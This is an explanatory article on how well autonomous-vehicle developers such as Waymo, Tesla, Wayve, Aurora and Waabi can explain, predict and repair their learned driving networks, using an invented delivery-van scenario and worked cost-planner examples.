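# How Well Autonomous-Vehicle Developers Understand Their Learned Driving Systems

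## What a learned driving system is, and what understanding one could mean

An autonomous vehicle is a car that software drives for some or all of a journey. The driving stack is all the software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. For about two decades engineers wrote much of the stack by hand, as rules. Companies such as Waymo, Tesla, Wayve and Motional now rely heavily on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights from data. Such a network can handle street scenes that nobody wrote a rule for. Because there is no written rule to look up, it is fair to ask how far its makers can explain, predict and repair what it does.

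### The four jobs of a driving stack

In an invented example, a car is driving along a street with one lane in each direction, and a delivery van has stopped ahead of it in the same lane. The car stops and waits eight seconds while a cyclist and another car come past in the opposite lane. Then it crosses the centre line, goes round the van and returns to its lane.

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the car's surroundings, such as a stationary van ahead, a cyclist approaching or a broken centre line. It includes working out where the car is. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning is choosing what the car will do, and the part of the stack that does this is called the planner. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides planning into choosing the route to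 the destination, the manoeuvre (wait or pass) and the exact motion.

Planning usually produces a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. It specifies both the car's path around the van and when the car will reach each point on that path. The timing matters when a cyclist is coming the other way. Control, the last step, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

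### Three ways to arrange them

In a modular stack, each job has its own software module, which outputs results that a person can read. The perception module might output a labelled box around the van, and the prediction module a likely track for the cyclist. If the car fails to brake, engineers can check whether the box was there, then whether the predicted track was sensible, then each later module's output. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) add in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that a team can replace one module without rebuilding the others.

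A drawback of the readable hand-over is that it discards whatever its designers did not include. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a detector that passes on a box and a class label but none of the surrounding context. On our street, a human driver can tell from the van's hazard lights and open rear doors that it is not about to move, but the planner never receives those details if the hand-over has no field for them. Mistakes also accumulate from module to module. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that engineers tune a detector for its detection score and a planner for safe, comfortable driving, so a better detection score need not make the driving any safer or more comfortable.

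An end-to-end model is one network, or a chain of networks trained together, that maps sensor data to a trajectory or directly to the controls. ALVINN, an early example from the late 1980s, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range reading, and its output set how sharply to turn. Between input and output were 29 hidden units with no labeled meanings.

Hybrid designs keep recognisable parts for detection, mapping, prediction and planning, but train them together to improve the final plan. UniAD, a research system from 2023, is the usual example. The parts pass each other embeddings instead of labelled boxes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the scene inside the network, and no person assigns the numbers a meaning. Whatever the network has retained about the hazard lights is somewhere in that list, probably spread over many entries. Other pieces of the network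 decode the embedding into intermediate outputs that people can read, such as objects and lanes.

An end-to-end system can still produce intermediate outputs that people can inspect, and recent research systems often do. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential designs retain object lists, maps and grids of occupied space. They call these systems end-to-end because training couples all the parts around the driving task. In their view, the useful design question is where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety checks and debugging.

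Readable outputs still need some caution. Engineers use some of them only during training and remove them before the network goes into a car. Others remain but have little influence on the driving. Chen and colleagues found that most of the research systems they surveyed treat such predictions as side tasks with no explicit effect on the final decision. A screen could show an accurate box around the van while the planner responded to something else in the embedding.

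### How such a system learns

Most training starts with imitation. Engineers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the network until its output resembles what the people did. They look for the weights θ that minimize the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), where s is a recorded situation, a is what the human driver did in it, π_θ(s) is what the network would do, and ℓ measures the difference between the two.

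Training adjusts the weights using gradients. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes these rates from the last layer of the network back to the first. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the recordings. In a jointly trained stack, the gradients run back through the whole chain, so an error in the planned trajectory around the van changes the weights that process the camera image. Joint training can therefore produce better driving than separate modules. It also makes the internal representations drift away from human categories, because training keeps whatever improves the trajectory, even if it matches no human concept.

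Imitation has known weaknesses. A network that strays slightly from the human driver's path reaches positions that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more errors and strays further. Dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings contain few examples of them. A network can also learn shortcuts, meaning it relies on correlations in the training data instead of the real cause. Chen and colleagues describe a car waiting at a red light. In frame after frame, its speed is zero and the human's foot is on the brake, so a network can do very well in training by learning that a stationary car should brake. The correlation breaks only when the light turns green. The same problem could arise when a car is stopped behind the van in our example.

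Reinforcement learning is the other main method. The network tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nearly all of this happens in simulation because the network crashes as it learns. In the 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driver trained by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with imitation. The more common approach, described by Nebot and Berrio Perez, starts with imitation to build a competent baseline, then uses reinforcement learning on rare and risky cases, many of them synthetic.

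The difficult part of the later phase is the score. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that it must combine safety, comfort, efficiency and obedience to traffic law in a single number. If the score rewards progress too much, the car will learn to squeeze past the van in front of the cyclist, and if it rewards progress too little, the car will learn to stay stopped behind the van.

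Engineers then test the network in one of two ways. Open-loop testing scores the network's plan against a recording. It is inexpensive and uses real sensor data, but the plan never takes effect, because the recorded car goes where the human driver took it. If the human waited eight seconds behind the van and the network would have gone safely after five, the network scores lower. If the network would have clipped the van's mirror and then reacted badly, the test doesn't show that reaction. Closed-loop testing lets the plan change what happens next, in a simulator or on a road, so it shows the consequences of errors and whether the network recovers from them. Its weakness in simulation is realism. Guan and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which a plan plays out against real recordings but the other road users do not react to it. They warn against comparing results across these kinds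 of test, and Chen and colleagues hold that good open-loop scores are not conclusive evidence of better driving.

### The black box

Learned driving systems are popularly seen as black boxes whose actions nobody can explain. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, written after two Tesla crashes in 2016, quoted Karl Iagnemma, founder of a company working on automated taxis, who said of end-to-end learning that its "output is a fairly inscrutable function". Later articles still present driverless cars this way. Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) opens with a passenger wondering why the car has halted on a clear road, and MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a car that brakes inexplicably in front of an emergency vehicle.

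The claim that "nobody can say why" is partly right, since a person who reads through the weights of a large network will learn nothing about vans. But it combines several complaints that call for different remedies, and a developer may be strong on one and weak on another. Even the 2016 article claimed less than its headline, describing the task of finding the feature behind a recognition error as hard, "though not impossible".

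### Five things that understanding could mean

Take the van again, and suppose that the car's developer has every record it could want.

The developer knows how it built and trained the system. Its engineers chose the layout of the network, the recordings and the formula for the score. They have a copy of every weight, and they can count how many double-parked vans were in the training data. Outsiders usually lack this knowledge, but an engineer could have all of it and still not know why the car waited eight seconds rather than four.

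Answering that question means explaining one past decision. A good answer identifies what made the difference on this street at this moment, such as the cyclist rather than the van's brake lights. It doesn't have to apply to any other street.

Predicting what the car would do in a new situation is a separate ability, such as predicting whether it would still have pulled out if the van had stopped just before a bend, or if the van had been an ambulance. Somebody who has watched the car pass a thousand vans may predict this well without any theory of how the network works. Researchers have also used prediction to test explanations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a proposal to judge a model's explanations by whether people who have read them can predict what the model will do.

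Tracing the computation means finding, for example, which entries in the embedding distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic, which later layers use them, and how they alter the trajectory. Engineers can log every multiplication, but they can't explain the computation from a log that large until someone finds meaningful units in it. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable if an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output, and they note that a system's size alone can prevent this even when the auditor can inspect every component.

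The last ability is repairing a fault without causing others. Suppose the car passes the van too closely, within reach of an opening door. In a modular stack, an engineer might raise a minimum clearance in the planner and then check what else depends on it. A jointly trained network may have no such number, so engineers add examples of wider passes and retrain it. Retraining changes weights that also affect how the car handles junctions, cyclists and roundabouts. The car may now give the van plenty of room but no longer enter narrow streets. Guan and colleagues say that debugging can be harder in a unified model. As a partial remedy, Xu and colleagues recommend recording which data went into each version of the model, so that engineers can trace a gain or a setback to the examples they added or removed. A team could keep these records and fix the clearance without tracing the network's computation.

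### Post hoc and faithful explanations

Many explanations for driving networks are post hoc, meaning that people compute them for a model that was not built to produce them. For example, a separate program might take the video and trajectory from our scene and produce the sentence "The car waited for the cyclist to pass."

The sentence is plausible, but it is faithful only if it names what actually caused the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software that is a standard reference for this distinction, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It adds that training a text generator on human-written explanations does not guarantee that its own explanations will be faithful.

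*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be correct about the world and still unfaithful. Waiting for the cyclist was the right thing to do, but the network may have waited because of the oncoming car, or because of the shortcut described above, in which a stationary car stays stationary. Kuznietsov and colleagues use a separate term for a weaker standard, calling a decision justifiable if someone can say why it was good, however the system arrived at it.

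The obvious check is to change the input and see whether the model's output changes. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reproduces a case in which deleting a pedestrian from the scene changes a driving model's command from "Stop" to "Go". Engineers could erase the cyclist from the van recording and run the planner again. If the car now pulls out early, the cyclist mattered. If it still waits, the cyclist may still have mattered, because the oncoming car might have been enough to hold it back. To find out, they would have to erase the cyclist and the oncoming car separately, then together. If the car still waits when the lane is empty, they should change the speed reading and see whether it moves.

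Papers disagree about how much such a test proves. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) treats systematic intervention as the proper standard, rather than asking people whether an explanation seems right. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) is stricter, arguing that a test that observes only a model's outputs shows whether the model is consistent with itself, and that testing faithfulness also requires examining the internal computation. For the van, erasing the cyclist gives good evidence about what the decision depended on, but not about how the system got from the cyclist's image to braking.

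The difference matters most when somebody acts on the explanation. An engineer who believes the sentence about the cyclist and wants the car to wait less will look for more recordings of cyclists. If the real cause was the speed reading, those recordings will not fix the problem, and the car will keep waiting behind vans on empty streets.

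## How Waymo, Tesla and other developers build their systems, and what they say about opacity

Most public knowledge of commercial driving networks comes from the companies' own blog posts, talks and interviews. One of the fuller accounts is from Waymo, the Alphabet company that sells driverless rides in about a dozen cities.

### The Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post, describes a large network with three main parts. Waymo built the first, the sensor fusion encoder, for fast reactions. It combines readings over time from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and produces a list of objects, some information about what they are, and embeddings.

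The second part is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text and produces text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then tuned it on driving data. Waymo uses it to interpret rare scenes that call for general knowledge, and gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. An object list might show room to drive past, but the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

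The third part, the world decoder, takes the outputs of the other two and generates the car's trajectory, predictions of what other road users will do, detailed maps and signals for checking the trajectory. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides presented at a machine-learning conference, includes a diagram that also has a label for "rationales & text tokens", but the slides do not show whether the planner uses them.

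Waymo keeps both encoders because a vision-language model alone is too slow and judges positions poorly. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that milliseconds count when, for example, something appears from behind a parked car (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

This is a hybrid design. Waymo trains the parts together, and they pass embeddings to each other. The model also produces what Waymo calls structured representations, meaning objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these to check the driving in the car, to run simulations and to score the network during training. They also let engineers test one part on its own. For example, engineers who know what was in a street scene can check whether the sensor fusion encoder found it all.

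Dolgov says the readable list is not enough on its own because nobody can write down a set of variables that is sufficient for good driving. Understanding AI suspects that the encoder works like MoST, a 2024 Waymo research system that gives each object its own learned list of numbers. Some of the numbers might distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, and others might capture where a pedestrian's arms are. Training, rather than the programmers, determines what goes into them.

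The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo adapts it into large "teacher" models and uses those to train smaller "student" models, a process called distillation. A student typically learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs. Waymo says its students retain the teachers' performance, and it gives the onboard student the same general structure as the foundation model. Distillation still complicates efforts to understand the car, because a student can reproduce its teacher's driving without arriving at it in the same way. If Waymo's engineers found the numbers in a teacher's embedding that mark a van as parked, they would have to search again in the student.

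Waymo builds three kinds of teacher model from one foundation model, and each teacher trains its own student models. The Driver drives, the Simulator generates traffic scenes for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic reviews the driving and flags what was poor. Waymo presents the shared foundation model as a strength, but it could also be a weakness. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) warns that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic built from the same foundation model may share the Driver's errors. If that model represents half-open van doors badly, the Driver may pass too close to one and the Critic may not flag it. Waymo also uses other evaluation methods and human judgment, which should catch some of these shared errors.

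### Waymo's objection to black boxes

The third of the ten lessons in the August post is that fewer, larger models are better. Developers once had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing when a light turned green, and Waymo says this became unmaintainable at scale. Larger models let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". The fourth lesson is "You can't build trust with a black box". Waymo says people have difficulty understanding how pure end-to-end systems, which take in raw pixels and output steering commands, reach decisions.

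These two lessons conflict. Whenever Waymo merges two modules, it removes a hand-over that an engineer could have inspected. And if the data determine what is relevant, engineers have no written list of what the network treats as relevant. Waymo anticipates the objection and replies that fewer models do not mean a single black box. In support, it mainly cites its onboard validation layer, a separate system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

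The validation layer may be a good reason to trust the car, but it does not resolve Waymo's complaint about pure end-to-end systems. If the planner proposes to pull out in front of the cyclist to pass the delivery van and the layer blocks it, engineers learn that the plan was dangerous but not why the planner proposed it. If the car instead waits behind the van for a minute on an empty street, the layer may find nothing to block. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, so engineers may have to ask why it accepts or rejects a plan.

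The structured representations are a better answer, because engineers can look up whether the cyclist was in the object list when the car pulled out. They could not do that with a network that output only steering. However, the world decoder also receives the embeddings, so engineers cannot tell from the object list alone what the decoder responded to. Waymo does not claim in either post that its engineers can trace a trajectory back through the embeddings to its cause. Its system is probably less opaque than the kind it criticises, and the advantage is likely larger for errors of perception than for errors of judgment.

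### Tesla's case for a single network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a computer-vision conference in October 2025, that the company had once used separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug" (Elluswamy, 2025). Tesla's cars now instead use one network that takes in camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The network has no explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road boundaries.

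Elluswamy mainly argues that engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the preferred timing changes with speed and situation. In another example, a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the puddle, while a rule against puddles would send it into the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether there is oncoming traffic and how far the car can see. In a post on X after the talk, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms. He said that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value.

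Elluswamy also thinks that too much information is lost between perception and planning. One Tesla waited for chickens to cross a road, and another backed up and went around geese that were standing still. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he said that the difference between the chickens and the geese showed in how they moved their legs, and he mocked the idea of building a chicken-leg detector to pass that detail along.

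The argument about values is incomplete. Human drivers do things that nobody wants a car to copy, so somebody still has to decide which human behaviors a network trained by imitation should keep. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives the example of rolling through stop signs. Chris Urmson, who co-founded the driverless-truck developer Aurora, expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to end up patching bits of code onto the output to stop such habits.

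Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar trade-off. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, its technology chief and its chief executive, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), consider how fast a car should go on a residential street lined with parked vehicles, where a child might run out. Slower is safer, but a car that is too slow is useless and holds everyone up. They want that balance to be transparent so that society can set it through regulation, and they doubt that regulators could dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end system. Elluswamy sees the difficulty of writing the balance down as a reason to learn it, while Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think the public cannot inspect or change a balance that nobody has written down. Both points seem right to some degree, since a legislature could set a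 maximum speed past parked cars but could hardly specify how a car should treat geese.

### What Tesla's engineers can still inspect

Elluswamy himself raised the question of how to debug the system. He said engineers can prompt the network for outputs besides controls, including a map of occupied space, other vehicles, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. He said it can also reconstruct the surroundings in three dimensions, so that engineers can view them from any angle. It does this with a version of Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as many small, blurred blobs. In his post on X, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduced in translation, he wrote that this reconstruction takes about 220 milliseconds. He acknowledged in the post that debugging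 an end-to-end system can be difficult, but did not consider it a major problem in practice because the model can also produce readable outputs. He added that a small version of the language reasoning model was already running in version 14 of Tesla's driving software.

These outputs are useful evidence of what the network has extracted from the video. If a cyclist is missing from the rebuilt scene, for example, engineers have a good clue to what went wrong. The outputs are weaker evidence of why the car acted as it did. Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car and that the other outputs are auxiliary. In the 2026 talk, he said engineers can attach the readable outputs during training, to help the network learn the right correlations, and detach them when the car drives.

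Elluswamy said that Tesla's network "can learn all kinds of spurious correlations" when it is trained to reduce its input to two numbers. He estimates that thirty seconds of driving gives it about two billion tokens, or small pieces of input. He wants it to learn the actual reasons for an action, such as braking because the vehicle ahead is signalling. Tesla addresses the problem largely with data, selecting rare and informative scenes from its customers' cars, which he said cover the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day. Better data should make spurious correlations rarer, but engineers cannot tell from it which ones remain.

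Tesla also replays old failures in a simulator, a second network trained to generate video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Elluswamy showed an incident in which a car had driven too close to a pedestrian, then a replay in which a newer driving network moved over sooner. A test like this can show that a fault is gone even if nobody has explained it, but only if the replay preserves whatever the driving network responds to. In this replay the stop sign had vanished, and Elluswamy said that it was not the important detail. He was probably right, but if the network had been using stop signs as a cue to slow down, the replay would have tested it on a different problem.

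### Wayve and Nvidia

Wayve, a London company, takes an approach close to Tesla's, using a single foundation model for the whole driving task. It designs the model to work with many kinds of sensors so that carmakers can license it. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the system produces a safety map of the developing traffic situation and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told him that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that nobody predicted.

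When Wayve launched Lingo-1, a model that answers questions about the car's driving, its chief executive Alex Kendall told Fortune (2023) that language was a powerful way to make a driving AI understandable. Wayve trained Lingo-1 on commentary that its drivers spoke as they drove, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Wayve's design may be less uniform than its pitch suggests. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram and could find no details of how it works.

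Schweiger (2026), in *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia launched Alpamayo in January, an open model intended as the planning and decision layer of future driving systems. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that they cannot study Waymo's or Tesla's models.

### Aurora, Mobileye and Waabi

Aurora gives the clearest account of what engineers gain from readable steps. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) imagines a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. With an undifferentiated end-to-end network, he writes, engineers can only find more data, retrain and hope the problem goes away. Aurora's engineers ask whether the system missed the signal, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or got all of this right and then made a bad decision. They can compare each internal prediction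 with what happened, correct the faulty one and test the correction.

Bagnell adds that this greatly reduces the data needed, because engineers can test whether the system reads lights correctly without trying every combination of surrounding traffic. That holds as long as the traffic doesn't affect how the system reads the light, as it does when a lorry hides the signal. He also slightly overstates the contrast with end-to-end systems, since Tesla's engineers could prompt their network for the colour of the light too. Aurora also claims that its system uses its predictions to drive, whereas Tesla's cars can drive without producing the readable outputs.

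Even so, Bagnell admits in a footnote that "we cannot expect to introspect arbitrarily deeply into statistical AI models", just as a driver may be able to report thinking that the light was red without having any insight into why. Aurora's method can find the step that went wrong, such as misreading a light, but the reason for the network's error may remain unknown.

Aurora and Mobileye also write some rules by hand. Aurora's rules, which Urmson calls invariants, include stopping at red lights, and the system learns the rest of its driving from expert drivers. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, combined with RSS, a written model of basic safety principles that the network does not have to learn. In 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare" because correcting one mistake in a single large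 network can damage its performance elsewhere. Mobileye now describes its system as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, and promises "explainable automated driving decisions" on its home page.

Waabi, another developer of driverless trucks, makes the strongest claim. Waabi's *Redefining safety* calls its end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" and says that it "can see exactly why a decision was made". In *The next frontier*, Waabi's founder, Urtasun, says the system forms interpretable abstractions of the world and reasons with them to choose an action. The claim is believable, and close to Aurora's, if Waabi means that engineers can see which objects and forecasts led to a plan. If Waabi means that they can explain the whole computation, the claim goes well beyond what Bagnell thinks possible, and Waabi offers no test or worked example to support it.

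The table compares the companies' own descriptions of their systems. Its account of the unnamed parts of Wayve's design comes from Understanding AI. "Explanation" means something different in nearly every row.

| Company | What it trains end to end | Readable outputs | Separate check | What it says about explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The whole foundation model, with three parts inside it | Objects, attributes, road layout | Onboard validation layer | Black boxes cannot earn trust, and its own system is not a single one |
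| Tesla | One network from video to steering and acceleration | Occupied space, objects, signs, 3D scene and text, on request | Elluswamy described none in October 2025 | Debugging can be hard, but readable outputs make it manageable |
| Wayve | One foundation model for the whole task | Safety map; answers in words from Lingo-1 | A "safety expert sub-system", without public details | Language can make the system understandable |
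| Mobileye | Some components | Results of separate sensing and planning stages | Written safety model (RSS) | Society should be able to see and set the trade-offs |
| Aurora | Several learned models, joined by meaningful predictions | Light colour, other drivers' likely actions and similar predictions | Written traffic rules (invariants) | Engineers can find the faulty step, but cannot look arbitrarily deep |
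| Waabi | The whole system | "Interpretable abstractions" | Redundant hardware and software, with a minimal-risk manoeuvre after a fault | "Fully interpretable" |

### What outsiders cannot check

The companies keep the weights of their onboard networks private, along with most of the tools their engineers use to examine those networks. They also choose which examples to show. Elluswamy's replay of the pedestrian incident was a success, but his audience could not know how many other replays had failed.

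In its published safety figures, Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This bears directly on safety, but it does not show how many of the remaining failures began with a missed object and how many with a bad plan. The most helpful number for judging how well engineers understand a system would be the share of failures for which they identified a cause, acted on it and saw the failure stop. None of the companies gives that number in these posts and talks.

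Outside review is starting, but it concentrates on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In June 2026 Edge Case announced that a three-month audit had found Aurora's safety case well structured and actively maintained. A developer could earn that verdict without being able to explain what happens inside its networks.

Each company also has a financial interest in how people see its rivals. Urtasun criticised other developers' "blackbox-like architectures" in a post announcing a $200 million funding round. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, and part of its appeal to investors is that it differs from companies like Waymo. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, notes that Waymo's December post followed deadly incidents involving pets. A spokesperson told her that the post was not a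 response to bad press and that Waymo wanted to show the AI community how its technology differed from its competitors'. Understanding AI suggests that the differences may be smaller than either side wants to admit. It argues that without the sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's and Wayve's.

Statements that go against a company's interest, such as Elluswamy's remark about debugging and Bagnell's footnote, therefore deserve extra weight. So does a statement from Nissan, a Wayve customer that plans to use Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028 and whose engineers are examining the system closely. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, told Reuters that the system was the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

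## Reading the objects, maps and planned paths that the system outputs

A driving network represents a delivery van as a pattern of numbers in an embedding. To draw the van on a screen, engineers convert those numbers into a shape with a position and a size. They do this with an output head, a small group of layers attached to the main network and trained on labelled examples.

### How an output head works

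The Interpretable Neural Motion Planner, presented in 2019 by researchers at Uber and the University of Toronto, is an early and well-documented example. One of its designers was Raquel Urtasun, who later founded Waabi. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a main network that takes in lidar readings and a detailed map and produces a grid of features, laid out as if seen from above. At each point of the grid, a detection head uses 12 template boxes of different sizes, proportions and orientations. For each template, it outputs the probability that a vehicle is there, along with corrections to the box's position, size and heading. It outputs these corrections for the present and for several moments over the next three seconds, so the same head provides both the vehicle's current position and its predicted path.

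The dataset contained about 1.4 million frames in 6,500 recorded scenes, with labelled boxes around the vehicles. The researchers trained the system on 5,000 of the scenes, using the boxes to adjust both the head and the main network beneath it. Heads for lanes or traffic lights work the same way, with different labels.

A head can output only the kinds of object that its training labels cover. Here the labels covered only vehicles, so the system could not draw a box around a pedestrian. The pedestrian's lidar reflections would still be in the features, however, and the planner could respond to them.

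Occupancy outputs deal with part of this problem. The head divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each cell will be occupied at a given moment. Engineers often use a flat grid seen from above, which they call a bird's-eye view. The system in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) has separate occupancy layers for vehicles, bicyclists and pedestrians, and it keeps objects of any shape, including ones to which it assigns a low probability. Tesla's occupancy networks likewise let a car avoid objects it cannot classify, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot now enables the car to perceive space around it*. Occupancy outputs lose detail, however, so an engineer cannot tell from a block of filled cells whether a van is parked or waiting in traffic.

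### The engineer's screen and the passenger's

Companies rarely publish their replay tools, but research papers print similar pictures. Zeng and colleagues show a street from above, with the map, the lidar points, a box around each detected vehicle and a line for its predicted path. The planned trajectory is in red and the human driver's actual path is in blue. Coloured patches mark the positions that the planner rated as good for the car at each future moment.

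On a screen like this, an engineer replaying the van scene could quickly see whether the car had detected the cyclist and how good its forecast was. A company's tool would normally also show the camera video and the confidence of each detection.

A passenger display draws on some of the same outputs, but its purpose is to reassure passengers. It typically shows nearby road users, the lanes and the path the car intends to take. Designers have good reason to leave out faint detections, competing forecasts and rejected trajectories, which would confuse passengers unfamiliar with such data. A passenger who sees a cyclist on the display can be fairly confident that the car detected the cyclist, but a cyclist's absence from the display doesn't establish that the car missed them.

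### Planners that score their options

Boxes and forecasts show what the system detected and expected. Some planners also show what they preferred, because they generate many candidate trajectories, give each one a cost and choose the cheapest. In its simplest form, the cost of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum:

C(τ) = w₁ · collision risk + w₂ · rule-breaking + w₃ · lack of progress + w₄ · discomfort

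The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term matters. Suppose our car is behind the van, the opposite lane is now clear, and a pedestrian is standing at the far kerb. The planner considers waiting, passing slowly and passing at normal speed. In this invented example, the weights are 100 for collision risk, 2 for crossing the centre line, 10 for lack of progress and 3 for discomfort. If the pedestrian is about to step out, passing slowly has a collision risk of 0.08, which adds 8 to its cost. If the pedestrian stays put, the risk is 0.01, which adds 1.

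| Candidate | Rules | Progress | Comfort | Collision, if the forecast is "steps out" | Total | Collision, if the forecast is "stays" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10.0** | 0 | 10.0 |
| Pass slowly | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 8 | 14.6 | 1 | **7.6** |
| Pass at normal speed | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 20 | 24.2 | 4 | 8.2 |

The planner selects waiting if the prediction head correctly forecasts that the pedestrian will step out. If the head wrongly forecasts that the pedestrian will stay, the planner selects passing slowly, and the car pulls out towards someone who is about to cross. An engineer who reads the cost terms can see that the collision term was 1 when it should have been 8, and can trace the error to the forecast.

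The same mistake could have another cause. With the correct forecast but a weight of 20 on progress, the planner would assign a cost of 20 to waiting and 18.6 to passing slowly, so the car would pull out anyway. Better pedestrian forecasts would not fix that. The car would behave the same way in both cases, and the main attraction of this kind of planner is that developers can tell the two causes apart.

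Learned planners rarely separate the parts of a cost this clearly. The 2019 planner has no separate terms for collision or comfort. A second head produces a cost map for each future moment, and a trajectory's cost is the sum of the values at the places it passes through. Nobody can label the right cost for a patch of road, so the planner is trained to give the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than randomly generated ones, by a wider margin if the random one is far from the driver's or breaks a traffic rule. An engineer can see from the map that the space beside the van had a high cost, but has to guess whether the cyclist, the van's door or the centre line was the reason.

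Zeng and colleagues compared this learned map with a handwritten cost based on the detections and forecasts. The handwritten cost was 0 for road the car could use, 255 for the area of any detected object and 100 for everything else, so anyone could recompute it and see the reason for a choice. Plans made with it overlapped with another vehicle within three seconds in 2.21% of cases, compared with 0.78% for the learned map. But the handwritten cost was crude, so the result doesn't show that a readable cost has to be worse.

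Later planners continued to score candidate plans. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learned a cost map from cameras alone and used it to score a fixed set of template trajectories. According to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), VADv2 learns from human driving to assign a probability to each plan in a large fixed set. These probabilities show which plan came second and how close it was, but not why the plans were ranked that way. *CLOVER* (2026) also ranks candidates, and cites another 2026 paper on planning by scoring.

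Some recent systems come closer to the weighted sum. For each candidate path, the planner in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) predicts the sub-scores the path would receive on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and combines them with its own overall score. This gives engineers named numbers again, but a network produces each one, so an engineer who finds a poor sub-score still has to work out why the network produced it.

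### When the planner does not use what the screen shows

In the 2019 planner, two branches of the same network produce the boxes and the cost map from shared features. The cost map does not take the boxes as input, so deleting every box would not change the chosen trajectory. The boxes are still good evidence of what the shared features contain.

When Zeng and colleagues trained the planner without box labels and without the penalty for breaking traffic rules, 1.42% of its plans led to an overlap within three seconds. Adding the box labels lowered this to 1.40%, and then adding the penalty lowered it to 0.78%. The labels made the system readable and reduced crossings of the solid yellow line, but they barely affected collisions.

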